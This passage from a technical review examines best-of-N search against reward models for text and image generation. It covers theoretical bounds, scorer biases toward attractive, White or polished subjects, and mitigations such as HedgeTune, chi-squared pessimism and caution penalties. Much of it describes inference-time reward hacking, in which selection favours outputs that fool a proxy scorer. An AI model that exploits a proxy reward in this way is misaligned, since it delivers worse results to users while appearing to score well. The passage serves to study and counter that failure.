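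The error term is closest to the winner's actual average overestimate when mistakes occur in about one output in N. Suppose the fooling pictures score 5, which is 7 too high. Then ε² is 7²/1,000 = 0.049. At N = 16, the error term is 0.89, but the reward model overestimates the winner by only 0.11 on average. At N = 1,000, the error term is 7.0 and the average overestimate is 4.4.

Huang and colleagues also prove lower bounds. For almost any N, there is a case with good coverage in which best-of-N loses about √(N · ε²). In this case, the reward model makes errors on outputs that the generator rarely produces but that a large search is likely to find. Whatever N a user chooses, there is also a case in which the loss is at least about ε^(2/3).

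No method can guarantee a loss below about ¼ · √(C · ε²), which is proportional to the reward model's error, ε. The alternative algorithm that Huang and colleagues propose comes within a constant factor of this limit. Reducing ε tenfold lowers the limit tenfold, but improves the guarantee for best-of-N by a factor of only 4.6.

Best-of-N nearly reaches the limit under a stricter coverage condition, in which the better policy makes each output at most a fixed number of times as likely as the generator does. The policy that returns the best tenth meets this condition with a factor of 10. Under this condition, the coverage term shrinks exponentially with N, so a much smaller search is enough and the error term stays low. A policy fails the condition if even 1% of its outputs are thousands of times as likely as they are under the generator.

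Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, object that this kind of bound ignores how the proxy rewards are distributed. They favour hard selection when few outputs score near the maximum, and more cautious selection when many do. Such a rule would need only proxy rewards, which are available for every prompt, and not correct answers, which aren't. In Gui, Shao and colleagues' data, however, the spread of the top scores was worse than chance at predicting where a smaller N would help. They did not test Hsu and colleagues' measure, so whether it would predict better is unknown.

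### When success means winning comparisons

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion by defining success and error differently. They argue that numerical measures of quality are often artificial, since people usually only say which of two outputs they prefer. Squared error is also a poor match for best-of-N, which uses only the ranking of the scores.

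They measure success by the true win rate against an ordinary output from the reference generator. They measure the reward model's error by ε_pw, the probability that it orders two ordinary outputs differently from the true reward, with half a point for a disagreement about a tie. The win rate of best-of-N then falls short of the better policy's by at most a constant times

N · ε_pw · log(1/ε_pw) + E_M, where M = N / log(1/ε_pw)

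The coverage term E_M is the total amount by which the better policy's probabilities exceed M times the generator's. For the policy that returns the best tenth of outputs, E_M is zero once M reaches 10. As in Huang and colleagues' bound, the error term arises because selection makes disagreements at most N times as common.

Sriraman and Block prove that every method that relies on sampling and scoring will, in some cases, lose at least about the minimum of M · ε_pw + E_M. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N matches this bound up to a logarithmic factor, so no other such method can offer a much better general guarantee for the win rate.

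Too large an N still does harm, because the error term keeps growing. In the example with the fooling pictures, the true win rate peaks at 94% at about N = 32 and falls to 38% at N = 1,000. Average quality peaks later, at about N = 80, because ordinary winners are still improving on average after the win rate has come too close to 100% for extra candidates to raise it much. The best N therefore depends on how success is measured, even with the same generator and scorer.

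### Why both results are true

Huang and colleagues assume small squared error and prove that best-of-N is suboptimal for average reward, whereas Sriraman and Block assume small pairwise error and prove that it is nearly optimal for win rate.

A reward model can have a small pairwise error and a large squared error, or the reverse. If it doubles every true score, its pairwise error is zero, but its squared error can be arbitrarily large. If many outputs have almost the same true quality, errors of a hundredth of a point keep the squared error tiny but can scramble the order of those outputs and make the pairwise error large.

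Rare outputs also affect average reward and win rate differently. Huang and colleagues' lower bound relies on outputs that the generator seldom produces but whose rewards differ greatly. An exceptionally good output can raise the average reward a lot, but in a comparison it counts as one win, just as a slightly better output does. Sriraman and Block explain that such cases therefore have little effect on the win rate, and they had to construct different ones for their own lower bound.

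The disagreement disappears when each answer is either right or wrong. The win rate is then one half plus half the difference in accuracy between the two methods, so maximising accuracy also maximises the win rate. In both analyses, a well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal in this case.

For open-ended text and images, the choice of metric depends on whether the size of a failure matters. If the pictures that fool the reward model had a quality of −200 instead of −2, the win rate would hardly change at any N, but the average quality of best-of-16 would fall from 1.7 to −1.4.

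## What happens when images are searched against aesthetic and preference scores?

Selecting images by a learned score reliably raises that score and often improves the images in other ways, but it can also make them match their prompts less well and look more alike. Ma, Tong and colleagues measured these trade-offs on FLUX.1-dev with the 200 DrawBench prompts. For each prompt, they generated 96 candidates, which takes 2,880 network passes, and kept the highest-scoring one.

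This search used the LAION aesthetic predictor, CLIPScore, ImageReward or an ensemble of all three. The ensemble ranks the candidates by each scorer and picks the one with the best average rank. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash then graded the selected images from 0 to 100 on accuracy to the prompt, originality, visual quality, internal consistency and emotional resonance. The last column gives Gemini's overall grade.

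| Search guided by | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Searching on either the aesthetic score or CLIPScore lowered the other, while Gemini's grade rose by about two points in both cases. Searching on the ensemble raised each score by 46% to 72% as much as searching on that score alone, and it earned the highest grade.

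Ma and colleagues used Gemini as a stand-in for human judges and collected no human ratings. In an ensemble search with 64 rounds, originality rose from 67.6 to 75.4, emotional resonance from 74.0 to 79.3 and accuracy from 89.4 to 93.8. Visual quality rose by only 0.6, and consistency did not change. Nearly three-quarters of the improvement came from originality and emotional resonance, the qualities for which a language model's scores are hardest to check.

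The search algorithm mattered less than the scorer. Ma and colleagues also tried zero-order search and "search over paths", which adds noise to half-finished images, denoises them again in several ways and keeps the best. Random search got the highest grade whichever scorer guided it. The two local methods sometimes lowered the other scores slightly less. For example, zero-order search on CLIPScore left the aesthetic score at 5.72, compared with 5.68 for random search, but it also raised CLIPScore a little less, which suggests it simply applied less search pressure.

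Search can also make up for a smaller generator. PixArt-Σ with ensemble search matched FLUX's ImageReward of 0.97, using about a tenth of the compute FLUX needs for one picture.

### Why the aesthetic score can cost accuracy

The aesthetic score did worse on T2I-CompBench, which measures only whether a picture matches its prompt. Riise and colleagues repeated the scorer comparison on Infinity, which builds a picture in 13 passes. The table gives results for three of the six categories, with 64 candidates on FLUX and 195 on Infinity.

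| Search guided by | FLUX: colour | FLUX: texture | FLUX: spatial | Infinity: colour | Infinity: texture | Infinity: spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Aesthetic score | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| CLIPScore | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| ImageReward | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Ensemble | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
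| LLaVA-OneVision | – | – | – | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

The texture score measures whether each object has the material the prompt specifies. On FLUX, aesthetic search lowered it from 0.629 to 0.583.

The texture score fell on both generators, which means that the prettier candidates have the wrong materials more often. The aesthetic predictor never sees the prompt, but that alone would not lower the score. If beauty and accuracy were unrelated, choosing the prettiest candidate would leave accuracy unchanged on average. Ma and colleagues suggest that the score falls because the predictor often favours highly stylised pictures that depart from the prompt. The spatial score rose on one generator and fell on the other, so the evidence for a general effect there is weak.

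On FLUX, ImageReward beat the ensemble in all six categories, although the ensemble had received a higher grade on DrawBench. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the aesthetic score, which makes up a third of the ensemble's ranking but does not help judge correctness. LLaVA-OneVision, a much slower vision-language model, was far better than ImageReward at judging objects' relative positions, but slightly worse on colour and texture.

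Riise and colleagues used search to raise the aesthetic score of Infinity's images on DrawBench. Random search with 54 images raised the score from 6.06 to 6.92 and lowered CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, from 0.71 to 0.68. Their most intensive search, a beam search with 390 images, raised the aesthetic score to 7.75 and lowered CLIPScore to 0.67. At these budgets, the match to the prompt worsened more slowly as the search grew.

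### Do the selected pictures stay within the learned distribution?

Ma and colleagues argue that search is safer than fine-tuning because it leaves the network unchanged. They say the selected images stay within the learned data distribution and only shift towards images that the scorer rates highly.

Best-of-N stays within the generator's distribution, because every picture it returns is an ordinary output of the generator. Best-of-96 can make a picture at most 96 times as likely as it would be in a single sample. But ordinary outputs can leave out half the prompt, so staying within the distribution doesn't guarantee a good picture.

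The claim can fail when the search uses the reward's gradient to adjust the noise vector. Tang and colleagues give an example in which every sample was out of distribution after 1,000 gradient steps, because the noise had left the thin shell on which random draws lie. In *StressDream* (2026), which steers video models, noise from outside the shell produced videos in which people blurred or turned into vehicles.

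Keeping the noise typical does not solve the problem. *MIRA* (2025) states that two similar noise vectors can lead to very different image distributions. It adds that plain reward maximisation over noise often produces high-contrast, oversaturated pictures that score well but look unnatural.

Gradient search against a reward model can override the prompt. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) tested three generators with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". It used ReNO, a method that optimises the noise by gradient, and took 20 steps towards a higher HPSv2.1 score. A separate network rated the attractiveness of the faces from 0 to 1. On PixArt-α, the average rose from 0.15 to 0.87.

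With search, the average HPSv2.1 score on PixArt-α rose from 0.284 to 0.348. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.009 before the search, so the increase is about 7 standard deviations. If those scores are normally distributed, fewer than one in ten billion images generated without search would reach the new average, and the best of 96 would be only about 2.5 standard deviations above the old average.

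On SDXL-Turbo the increase was only 2.1 standard deviations, about what best-of-32 would achieve, and attractiveness rose from 0.49 to 0.69. Mannering and colleagues did not run best-of-N, so it is not known whether selection would change the faces as much at the same score.

The claim can fail at a different point under gradient guidance, which changes the denoising steps themselves, so the network may receive half-finished pictures that it would hardly ever have produced. Gradients may offer too little benefit to justify these risks. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Ma and colleagues followed the gradient and rescaled the noise to its usual length after each step. At roughly equal compute, this method improved faster than zero-order search at first but ended with no clear advantage.

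### Less variety across many pictures

Best-of-N can reduce variety even when every selected picture is good. Ma and colleagues generated pictures of ImageNet classes and selected those that a DINO- or CLIP-based classifier most confidently assigned to the requested class. With more search, precision (the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones) kept rising, while recall (the share of real pictures that the generated set covers) kept falling. FID, which depends on both, eventually began to get worse.

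The winning images were alike across searches because the classifier scores each picture alone. Suppose it is most confident about goldfish seen from the side. Searches for a goldfish then tend to return side views, since the score doesn't reward a view from above. This happens even though the candidates in each search are as varied as ever.

Ma and colleagues avoided the problem by using FID itself to choose each batch, which moved the statistics of the whole set closer to those of real photographs. This method requires a reference set, which a user with a single prompt doesn't have. Local search also helped, since each search stayed near its own random starting point. But when they allowed larger steps, FID began to rise after about 1,000 network passes.

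The loss matters to someone building a dataset or running a service that answers the same prompt for thousands of people, but not to someone who wants one picture of a goldfish.

### Brightness, polish and cheerfulness

In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared nine reward models on inpainting, in which a generator fills a gap in a picture. For each gap, they generated 16 candidates and trained the generator to prefer the highest-scoring one to the lowest. They concluded from example pictures that HPSv2 favours bright light, busy detail and vivid colour, while PickScore favours dim light, simple compositions and muted colour.

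The effect of these biases depended on the generator. BrushNet already produces vivid pictures. Training it on HPSv2's choices raised its average GPT-4 grade on one benchmark only from 79.4 to 79.9, while training it on PickScore's choices raised the grade to 82.7. FLUX.1 Fill produces plainer pictures, and training it on HPSv2's choices gave a slightly higher grade than training it on PickScore's, 84.7 against 84.2. A reward model's bias can therefore be mistaken for accuracy when it corrects a fault in the generator. With more training on HPSv2's choices, the other reward models' scores kept improving while GPT-4's grades fell. The team suspects that the reward models share some biases, which would make them unreliable for checking one another.

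Preference scorers also tend to rate a polished picture higher when the prompt asks for something else. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, rewrote 300 ordinary captions to request qualities that raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. Image generators made one picture from each original caption and one from its rewrite. The scorers then had to pick the picture that better matched the rewritten prompt. A large vision-language model, whose judgements agreed closely with human raters', supplied the correct answers.

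| Scorer | Trained on human preferences | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | No | 96.5% |
| CLIP | No | 91.3% |
| PickScore | Yes | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1% |

ImageReward was built on BLIP, so its lower score is probably not because it failed to understand the prompts. HPSv3 did worse than guessing. If a user asked for a badly lit picture and the two candidates were a faithful image and a conventional one, best-of-2 with HPSv3 would return the conventional one 62% of the time. This overstates the risk for an ordinary search, because real candidates all come from the same prompt and usually differ less than these pairs.

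The same team edited pictures of happy people to make them look angry, fearful or sad, and gave the scorers prompts that described the negative emotion. HPSv3 scored the matching picture highest for 19% of the angry prompts, 32% of the fearful ones and 44% of the sad ones. BLIP did so for 96%, 79% and 95%.

Real photographs also scored lower than clean generated images. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain or unusual exposure, and generated a clean version of each scene. HPSv3 scored the clean version 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale from roughly 0 to 15, even though the prompt asked for the photograph's style.

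### Faces

People who rank pictures of faces by quality are influenced by how attractive the faces are. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank sets of four face pictures and told them that all four were AI-generated, although two were real photographs. Participants tended to give the higher rank to whichever of the two real faces they found more attractive. They did so even when asked about "image fidelity/quality" (p = 0.0018), although the effect was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference.

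In a leaderboard simulated from these rankings, attractive generated faces finished 124 Elo points ahead of less attractive real ones, which corresponds to winning about two comparisons in three.

Preference scorers have the same bias. Mannering and colleagues edited 40 facial attributes one at a time, and attractiveness correlated most strongly with scores from PickScore (0.64), HPSv2.1 (0.68), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49). For ImageReward, the correlation was 0.30, and it disappeared when the captions described each picture in detail. ImageReward's guidelines for annotators put less weight on personal taste, which may explain the difference.

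Ordinary generated faces vary in many ways at once, so the correlations are lower. With HPSv3, they ranged from 0.09 on FLUX.2 to 0.35 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. If the relationship is linear and holds within a single prompt, choosing the best of 64 images would raise attractiveness by 2.34 standard deviations times the correlation, or about 0.2 standard deviations on FLUX.2 and 0.8 on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

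*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used ReNO to test what else changes when a search optimises pictures of people. Optimising for PickScore raised the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Another test used prompts that named an occupation but no race, with starting noise chosen to produce a person of a particular race and gender. Optimising for ImageReward changed 76.1% of the non-White people into people whom a classifier labelled White. Optimising for HPS, an earlier scorer in the HPSv2 family, did so for 89.2%.

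The starting noise was unusual, so some of this change might be a return to the generator's default. But when the team minimised the score instead, the people pictured kept their original race more often, which suggests the scorers cause much of the change. Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored, without any optimisation, sets of pictures that differed mainly in race or gender. On average, HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest and pictures of Asian people lowest, even for prompts with negative words such as "dishonest".

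The researchers conclude that best-of-N applies the same filter. They did not test this directly, but the rankings support it because best-of-N selects by rank alone. The size of the effect would depend on how much the candidates for one prompt vary in race. If every candidate shows a White doctor, the selected image will too, regardless of the scores.

### What human raters can reveal

These results make it harder to check a search with human votes. If voters and scorers both favour attractive faces, voters will confirm the scorer's choice whether or not the picture is better. Asking voters about realism has a similar weakness, because people in an experiment cited by Mannering and colleagues were more likely to believe that an attractive face was real.

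It helps to ask human raters more specific questions. Guimarães and Perona exposed the weakness of the tree search DSearch by asking people only whether each picture matched its prompt. A general vote on which picture looked better might have missed it.

In *PreviewDiff* (2026), nine raters who did not know the study's purpose compared the outputs of three methods on 360 image prompts, choosing the best picture once for style and once for content. The researchers did not allow ties, because raters had found the styles so similar that they often chose a tie. Forcing a choice gives cleaner percentages, but when raters see no difference, their choices are close to random or depend on something incidental. In the forced-choice study in *ProxySearch* (2026), both pictures were generated, so the answers measured how natural each one seemed, not whether it was real.

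### Whose taste, and what an average loses

The LAION predictor was trained on a set of logos as well as the contest photographs and AI-generated pictures. Taylor and colleagues found that only 18 volunteers rated the logos, and that most of the logos and AI-generated pictures had just one rating. LAION's founder gave the three datasets equal weight because the results suited his taste.

To see what the predictor had learned, Taylor and colleagues scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 reached 6.5, a common threshold for high quality, and 132 of those were oil paintings or Japanese woodblock prints. None of the 177 came from the Egyptian or Islamic departments, or from the department for Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas. This is partly because these departments hold many objects, and the predictor gives low scores to photographs of objects. But it also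 gave low scores to flat works in unfamiliar styles. In a second collection, WikiArt, none of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached even 6.

HPSv3 drew on a broader set of pictures, but its developers selected for agreement among raters. Guo and colleagues point out that annotators had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time to qualify, and that training used only pairs on which confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. Such filtering removes careless answers, along with pictures that people disagree about even when they rate carefully. About 89% of the annotators were between 18 and 40.

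Averaging has a similar effect. The contest data include about 200 votes per photograph, and their compilers found that the pictures voters disagreed about most tended to be unconventional. The LAION predictor was trained only on the averages, so a photograph that half the voters rate 10 and half rate 2 has the same target score as one that everybody rates 6.

Suppose half the users rate a vivid picture 9 and a muted one 3, and the other half do the opposite. Both pictures average 6. If everyone rates a third picture 6.5, selecting with a perfect predictor of the average rating will return it for every user, though each would have preferred one of the other two. The blog post *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) also describes how merging two groups' preferences gives a blend that satisfies neither.

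One response is to build a model for a particular taste. In BFL's *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX, calls its model "opinionated" and says it overcomes the oversaturated "AI look". Guo and colleagues found that this model followed their unconventional prompts better than the other FLUX versions they tried, including one tuned for general aesthetic appeal. A search can also target a particular taste by using a scorer trained on one person's choices, but only if that person has made enough choices to train it.

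## Can search be made safe to scale?

Several methods can stop a larger search from making outputs worse, but each needs some information about true quality or about where the proxy reward is unreliable. Some use measurements of true quality to choose N. Others keep N large and either lower the scores of candidates that the reward model may have misjudged or sometimes return a candidate other than the highest-scoring one. Most of the evidence comes from text. The closest equivalents for images are the ensemble that ranks pictures by three scorers and the tempered particle sampler, both described earlier.

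### Choosing N by measuring true quality

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose an algorithm called HedgeTune that looks for the N at which true quality peaks. It starts from a sample of outputs, each with a proxy reward and a true-quality score. It converts the proxy rewards to ranks u between 0 and 1, and then solves this equation for N:

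∫ Q(u) · (1 + N · log u) · u^(N−1) du = 0, for u from 0 to 1

Q(u) is again the average true quality at rank u, and the left side is proportional to the slope of the quality curve. Increasing N slightly makes outputs ranked above e^(−1/N) more likely and those ranked below it less likely. At N = 10, this threshold is the 90.5th percentile. Quality peaks when the outputs that gain probability are, on balance, no better than those that lose it.

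HedgeTune can also tune the temperature of soft best-of-N, or the average number of candidates in best-of-Poisson. For each prompt, best-of-Poisson draws a random number of candidates, 1 plus a Poisson variable with mean μ, and returns the highest-scoring one. Because μ doesn't have to be a whole number, users can adjust the search pressure more finely than with best-of-N. When the scores are ranks, best-of-Poisson also nearly matches the tilted distribution, with a KL divergence at most 0.007 nats higher for the same average reward.

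Plain best-of-N is already near that optimum, so Best-of-Poisson offers little practical gain. It needs 4.7 candidates on average to match the 80% proxy win rate of best-of-4, and saves at most 0.02 nats of KL divergence. It also overoptimises as μ grows, so μ needs tuning as much as N does.

Khalaf and colleagues tested the methods on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses per prompt, using an established reward model as the gold standard and much smaller models as proxies. When the gold score rose and then fell as selection became stronger, tuning found the peak. When a proxy's scores consistently disagreed with the gold model's, the best setting was no selection.

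HedgeTune searches for a single turning point, and Khalaf and colleagues argue that there is never more than one. That is true if average quality changes direction at most once along the proxy ranking, but not in general. Suppose quality is 0 in the bottom half of the ranking, 1 from there to the 99th percentile, 0 again up to the 99.99th, and 2 above that. The average quality of best-of-N is then 0.9 at N = 10, 0.2 at N = 1,000 and 2.0 at N = 100,000. Plotting the whole curve of quality against N avoids mistaking a trough or a minor peak for the best setting.

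HedgeTune's main drawback is labelling, because every output in the sample needs a true-quality score. The estimator from Schweisthal and colleagues, described earlier, needs only one rated output per prompt. With 512 stored responses to each of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, rating every response would take 675,328 labels, while their method would take 1,319.

They offer two rules for choosing N from the estimates. Value Maximization takes the N with the highest estimated quality. Safe Improvement takes the N whose improvement over a single draw has the highest lower confidence bound, or N = 1 if no lower bound is above zero.

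Suppose best-of-8 appears to add 3 points of accuracy, give or take 2, and best-of-64 appears to add 5, give or take 6. Value Maximization picks best-of-64, while Safe Improvement picks best-of-8 because the lower bound on the gain is +1 for best-of-8 and −1 for best-of-64.

Someone who tries many values of N will probably find one that looks good by luck, so Safe Improvement uses wider intervals that hold for all the values at once. With enough data, the chosen N is at least as good as N = 1 with a probability of about 95%, or whatever level the user sets. This guarantee covers average quality on prompts like those in the data, so individual prompts can still get worse answers.

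Schweisthal and colleagues tested the rules on Qwen3.5-4B with OASST-RM, a pairing for which selection doesn't help. Always using N = 256 often lowered accuracy. Both rules made harmful choices less often, and Safe Improvement made them least often. But the estimates are imprecise when N is large, so Safe Improvement may reject a large N that would have helped. In a simulation, the 95% interval for average quality was 0.05 wide at N = 8 and 0.46 wide at N = 256.

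### Returning something other than the top candidate

The simplest alternative selection rule comes from Sriraman and Block. It draws N candidates and returns a random one from the top 1/M by proxy reward. With N = 1,000 and M = 64, it returns one of the 16 highest-scoring candidates. The rule makes any output at most about M times as likely as it was under the reference generator, no matter how large N is.

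The scorer in the earlier example is exact except that it overrates one picture in 1,000. Best-of-1,000 returns an overrated picture 63% of the time, and the average true quality is −0.1. Choosing at random from the 16 highest-scoring of the 1,000 candidates returns one about 6% of the time, and the average true quality is 2.2. Plain best-of-N peaks at an average of 2.1, with only about 80 candidates.

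The result depends on M. If M is 1,000 and N is very large, the top 1/M is almost all fooling pictures and the average quality is close to −2. Sriraman and Block prove that the error term in their win-rate bound grows with M instead of N. They still expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice for people who don't need quality to stay steady as N grows.

Soft best-of-N, which picks a candidate with probability proportional to e^(score/λ), also limits search pressure. Aminian and colleagues convert the scores to ranks before applying it. With λ = 1/64 and a large N, the selected candidate has almost the same distribution as under best-of-64.

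With raw scores, the protection depends on how much the scorer overrates the pictures that fool it. If those pictures score 5, soft best-of-N with 100,000 candidates can't reach an average quality above about 0.8 at any λ, because a λ low enough to favour the best ordinary pictures favours the fooling ones even more.

Aminian and colleagues tested soft best-of-N on prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, and used a language model to score how harmless the replies were. When they selected replies with a weak reward model, plain best-of-N got worse at large N, and soft best-of-N reduced this decline. But all the scores with that reward model were within a few hundredths of each other. With a stronger reward model, selection raised the score by about a third of the scale. In their theory, plain best-of-N is the better choice when the reward model has no errors.

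#### A penalty on rare outputs

Huang and colleagues limit search pressure with a different measure of distance from the reference generator. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, maximises the average proxy reward minus β times the chi-squared divergence:

½ · E[ (new probability / old probability − 1)² ]

The average is over the reference generator's outputs. Squaring the ratio heavily penalises raising the probability of rare outputs. The distribution described earlier, which raised the probability of an enormous error from one in a billion to one in 200, has a KL divergence of 0.07 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 12,500.

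The best distribution under this penalty is

p(y) · max(0, (r(y) − c)/β)

where c is a normalising constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. An output's weight rises in a straight line with its score instead of exponentially, and outputs that score below c get no weight.

The algorithm chooses c so that the candidates' weights average 1. For the eight bicycle pictures with β = 0.5, c is −0.13. The sixth picture has a score of 1.38, so its weight is (1.38 + 0.13)/0.5 = 3.02. The third has a weight of 2.22.

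The next step, rejection sampling, goes through the candidates one at a time, accepts each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the highest possible weight, and returns the first one it accepts. If scores cannot exceed 2, the highest possible weight is 2.13/0.5 = 4.26, so the algorithm accepts the third picture with probability 52% and the sixth with probability 71%. In the order given, the third is the more likely result because the algorithm reaches it before the sixth. Over many random orders, the sixth picture is the most frequent result.

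Here β sets the search pressure and N only has to be large enough. For a fixed β, the method's guaranteed average reward doesn't fall as N grows. With the best β, the guarantee is within a constant factor of the best any method can offer, but the method needs more candidates than best-of-N. In the earlier example with C = 10 and ε = 0.001, best-of-N did best with 464 candidates, while pessimism needs about 3,000, again leaving out constants and logarithms.

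Huang and colleagues compared the method at its best β with best-of-8,192. The table gives the percentage change in GSM8K accuracy relative to a single draw.

| Reward model | Mistral-7B, pessimism | Mistral-7B, best-of-8,192 | Llama-3-3B, pessimism | Llama-3-3B, best-of-8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | +4.2 | −12.1 | +5.2 | −4.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +25.4 | +22.5 | +14.4 | +11.5 |
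| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +57.3 | +58.3 | +27.5 | +27.4 |
| ArmoRM (8 billion) | +53.2 | +63.7 | +29.7 | +30.5 |

Pessimism turned a loss into a small gain with the weakest reward model, but reduced the gain on Mistral-7B with the strongest. The comparison gives pessimism an advantage because the researchers tuned β but not N.

#### Why the chi-squared method can lose on win rate

Sriraman and Block prove that the chi-squared method's shortfall in win rate can be arbitrarily many times larger than that of their own rule, even with the best β.

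The method's weights depend on the sizes of the scores, but the order of the scores matters more for winning comparisons. Suppose a scorer gives the fooling pictures 1 and all the others between 0 and 0.0001, in the right order. Unless β is tiny, the linear weights hardly distinguish ordinary pictures from each other, and if it is tiny, the fooling pictures get most of the weight. No setting of β does noticeably better than choosing a picture at random, whereas a random choice from the top 1/64 wins about 93% of comparisons. Converting the scores to ranks first would solve the problem in this example.

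#### Adapting to the prompt

Best-of-Tails, by Hsu and colleagues, sets the degree of pessimism separately for each prompt. It uses the top √N scores to estimate how crowded the region near the maximum score is, and then gives each candidate the weight

[1 + (α − 1) · r/λ]^(1/(α−1))

The parameter α, which sets the exponent, is close to 1 when few candidates score near the maximum and approaches 2 when many do. The weights are exponential at α = 1, as in soft best-of-N, and linear at α = 2. With λ = 0.1, a candidate that scores 0.9 gets 20 times the weight of one that scores 0.6 under exponential weights, 1.9 times at α = 1.5, and 1.4 times under linear weights.

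Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails with up to 1,024 candidates on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general instructions. As the number of candidates grew, true quality eventually fell with plain and soft best-of-N, and it stopped improving early with the chi-squared method. Best-of-Tails reached higher true quality than the chi-squared method and did not decline later. However, the formula they give for the chi-squared method omits the constant c, so even low-scoring candidates keep some weight. If they ran it that way, the omission may partly explain why it stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails also has extra settings to tune, and its estimate is noisy with fewer than about 50 candidates.

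#### Favouring typical candidates

Jinnai and colleagues' *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling* favours candidates that resemble the others. It scores each candidate by its proxy reward plus a multiple of its average similarity to the rest of the pool, and returns the candidate with the highest score.

The rule penalises replies that resemble few others in the pool. This removes the advantage of a reply that exploits the reward model in an odd way, but it also penalises a correct solution that uses an unusual method. The rule also has to compare every pair of candidates, which means 2,016 comparisons for a pool of 64.

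### Correcting the score

Yu, Wu and Block penalise unfamiliar responses without comparing candidates with one another. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on ordinary responses from the generator. The network learns to do this well for familiar kinds of response but not for others, so its prediction error measures how unfamiliar a response is. The adjusted score is

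proxy reward − w · prediction error

They call this "caution" because it reverses curiosity, a technique that gives a reinforcement learning system a bonus for reaching states that such a network predicts badly.

The same calculation shows how a pessimistic rule can change the choice of a bicycle picture. Suppose the sixth picture has an odd texture and a prediction error of 0.9, while the third has an error of 0.2. With w = 1, the sixth picture's score falls from 1.38 to 0.48 and the third's from 0.98 to 0.78. Best-of-N returns the sixth picture, and the pessimistic rule returns the third. The pessimistic rule chose better if the reward model overrated the sixth picture because of its texture, but it discarded the best candidate if that picture was unusual because it was exceptionally good.

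Yu, Wu and Block trained the network on responses to GSM8K training problems, then tested it with OASST-RM on three benchmarks. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model only | Reward model and penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
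| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised the peak and removed most of the decline that followed. On the other two benchmarks, selecting the most familiar response without using the reward model worked better than combining familiarity with reward. This is good evidence that familiarity is a useful signal, but it also shows that the reward model was poor on those tasks. A better reward model might benefit less from the penalty.

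The penalty needs no labels, and computing it takes about as long as scoring the response, but its weight has to be tuned. On GSM8K, accuracy at N = 512 was 72.5% with a weight of 0.2 and 81.0% with a weight of 0.8. Accuracy never exceeded 74.9% when the target was a random network's activations, as in the original curiosity technique.

#### Several reward models

Another way to correct the score is to combine several reward models, for example by averaging their scores or taking the lowest. This works to the extent that they make different mistakes.

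With the noisy scorer described earlier, whose errors vary as much as quality does, best-of-64 selects responses with an average true quality of 1.7. Averaging five such scorers with independent errors raises this to 2.1, close to the 2.3 of a perfect scorer. If the scorers share half of their error variance, averaging five gives only 1.85, and adding more cannot raise quality above about 1.9.

The same applies to rare mistakes. If five scorers are each fooled by a different texture, taking the lowest score removes the advantage of pictures that fool one of them, but combining the scores doesn't help when the same texture fools all five.

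The two best-known studies of ensembles for text fit this account. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found that ensembles reduce overoptimisation. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

The image studies described earlier are consistent with this, since a second classifier helped but reward models may share biases. An ensemble also multiplies scoring time. Five scorers as slow as LLaVA-OneVision would take 2.5 seconds per picture, about three times as long as Infinity takes to generate it.

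### Would a well-tuned N do as well?

On tasks with right and wrong answers, best-of-N with a well-tuned N often does as well as these methods. Huang and colleagues report that it performed about as well as pessimism. Sriraman and Block interpret the same experiments as mostly favouring it, because it either was more accurate or needed fewer samples. The bounds described earlier predict this, but they leave more room to improve on best-of-N for open-ended text and images, which have been tested less.

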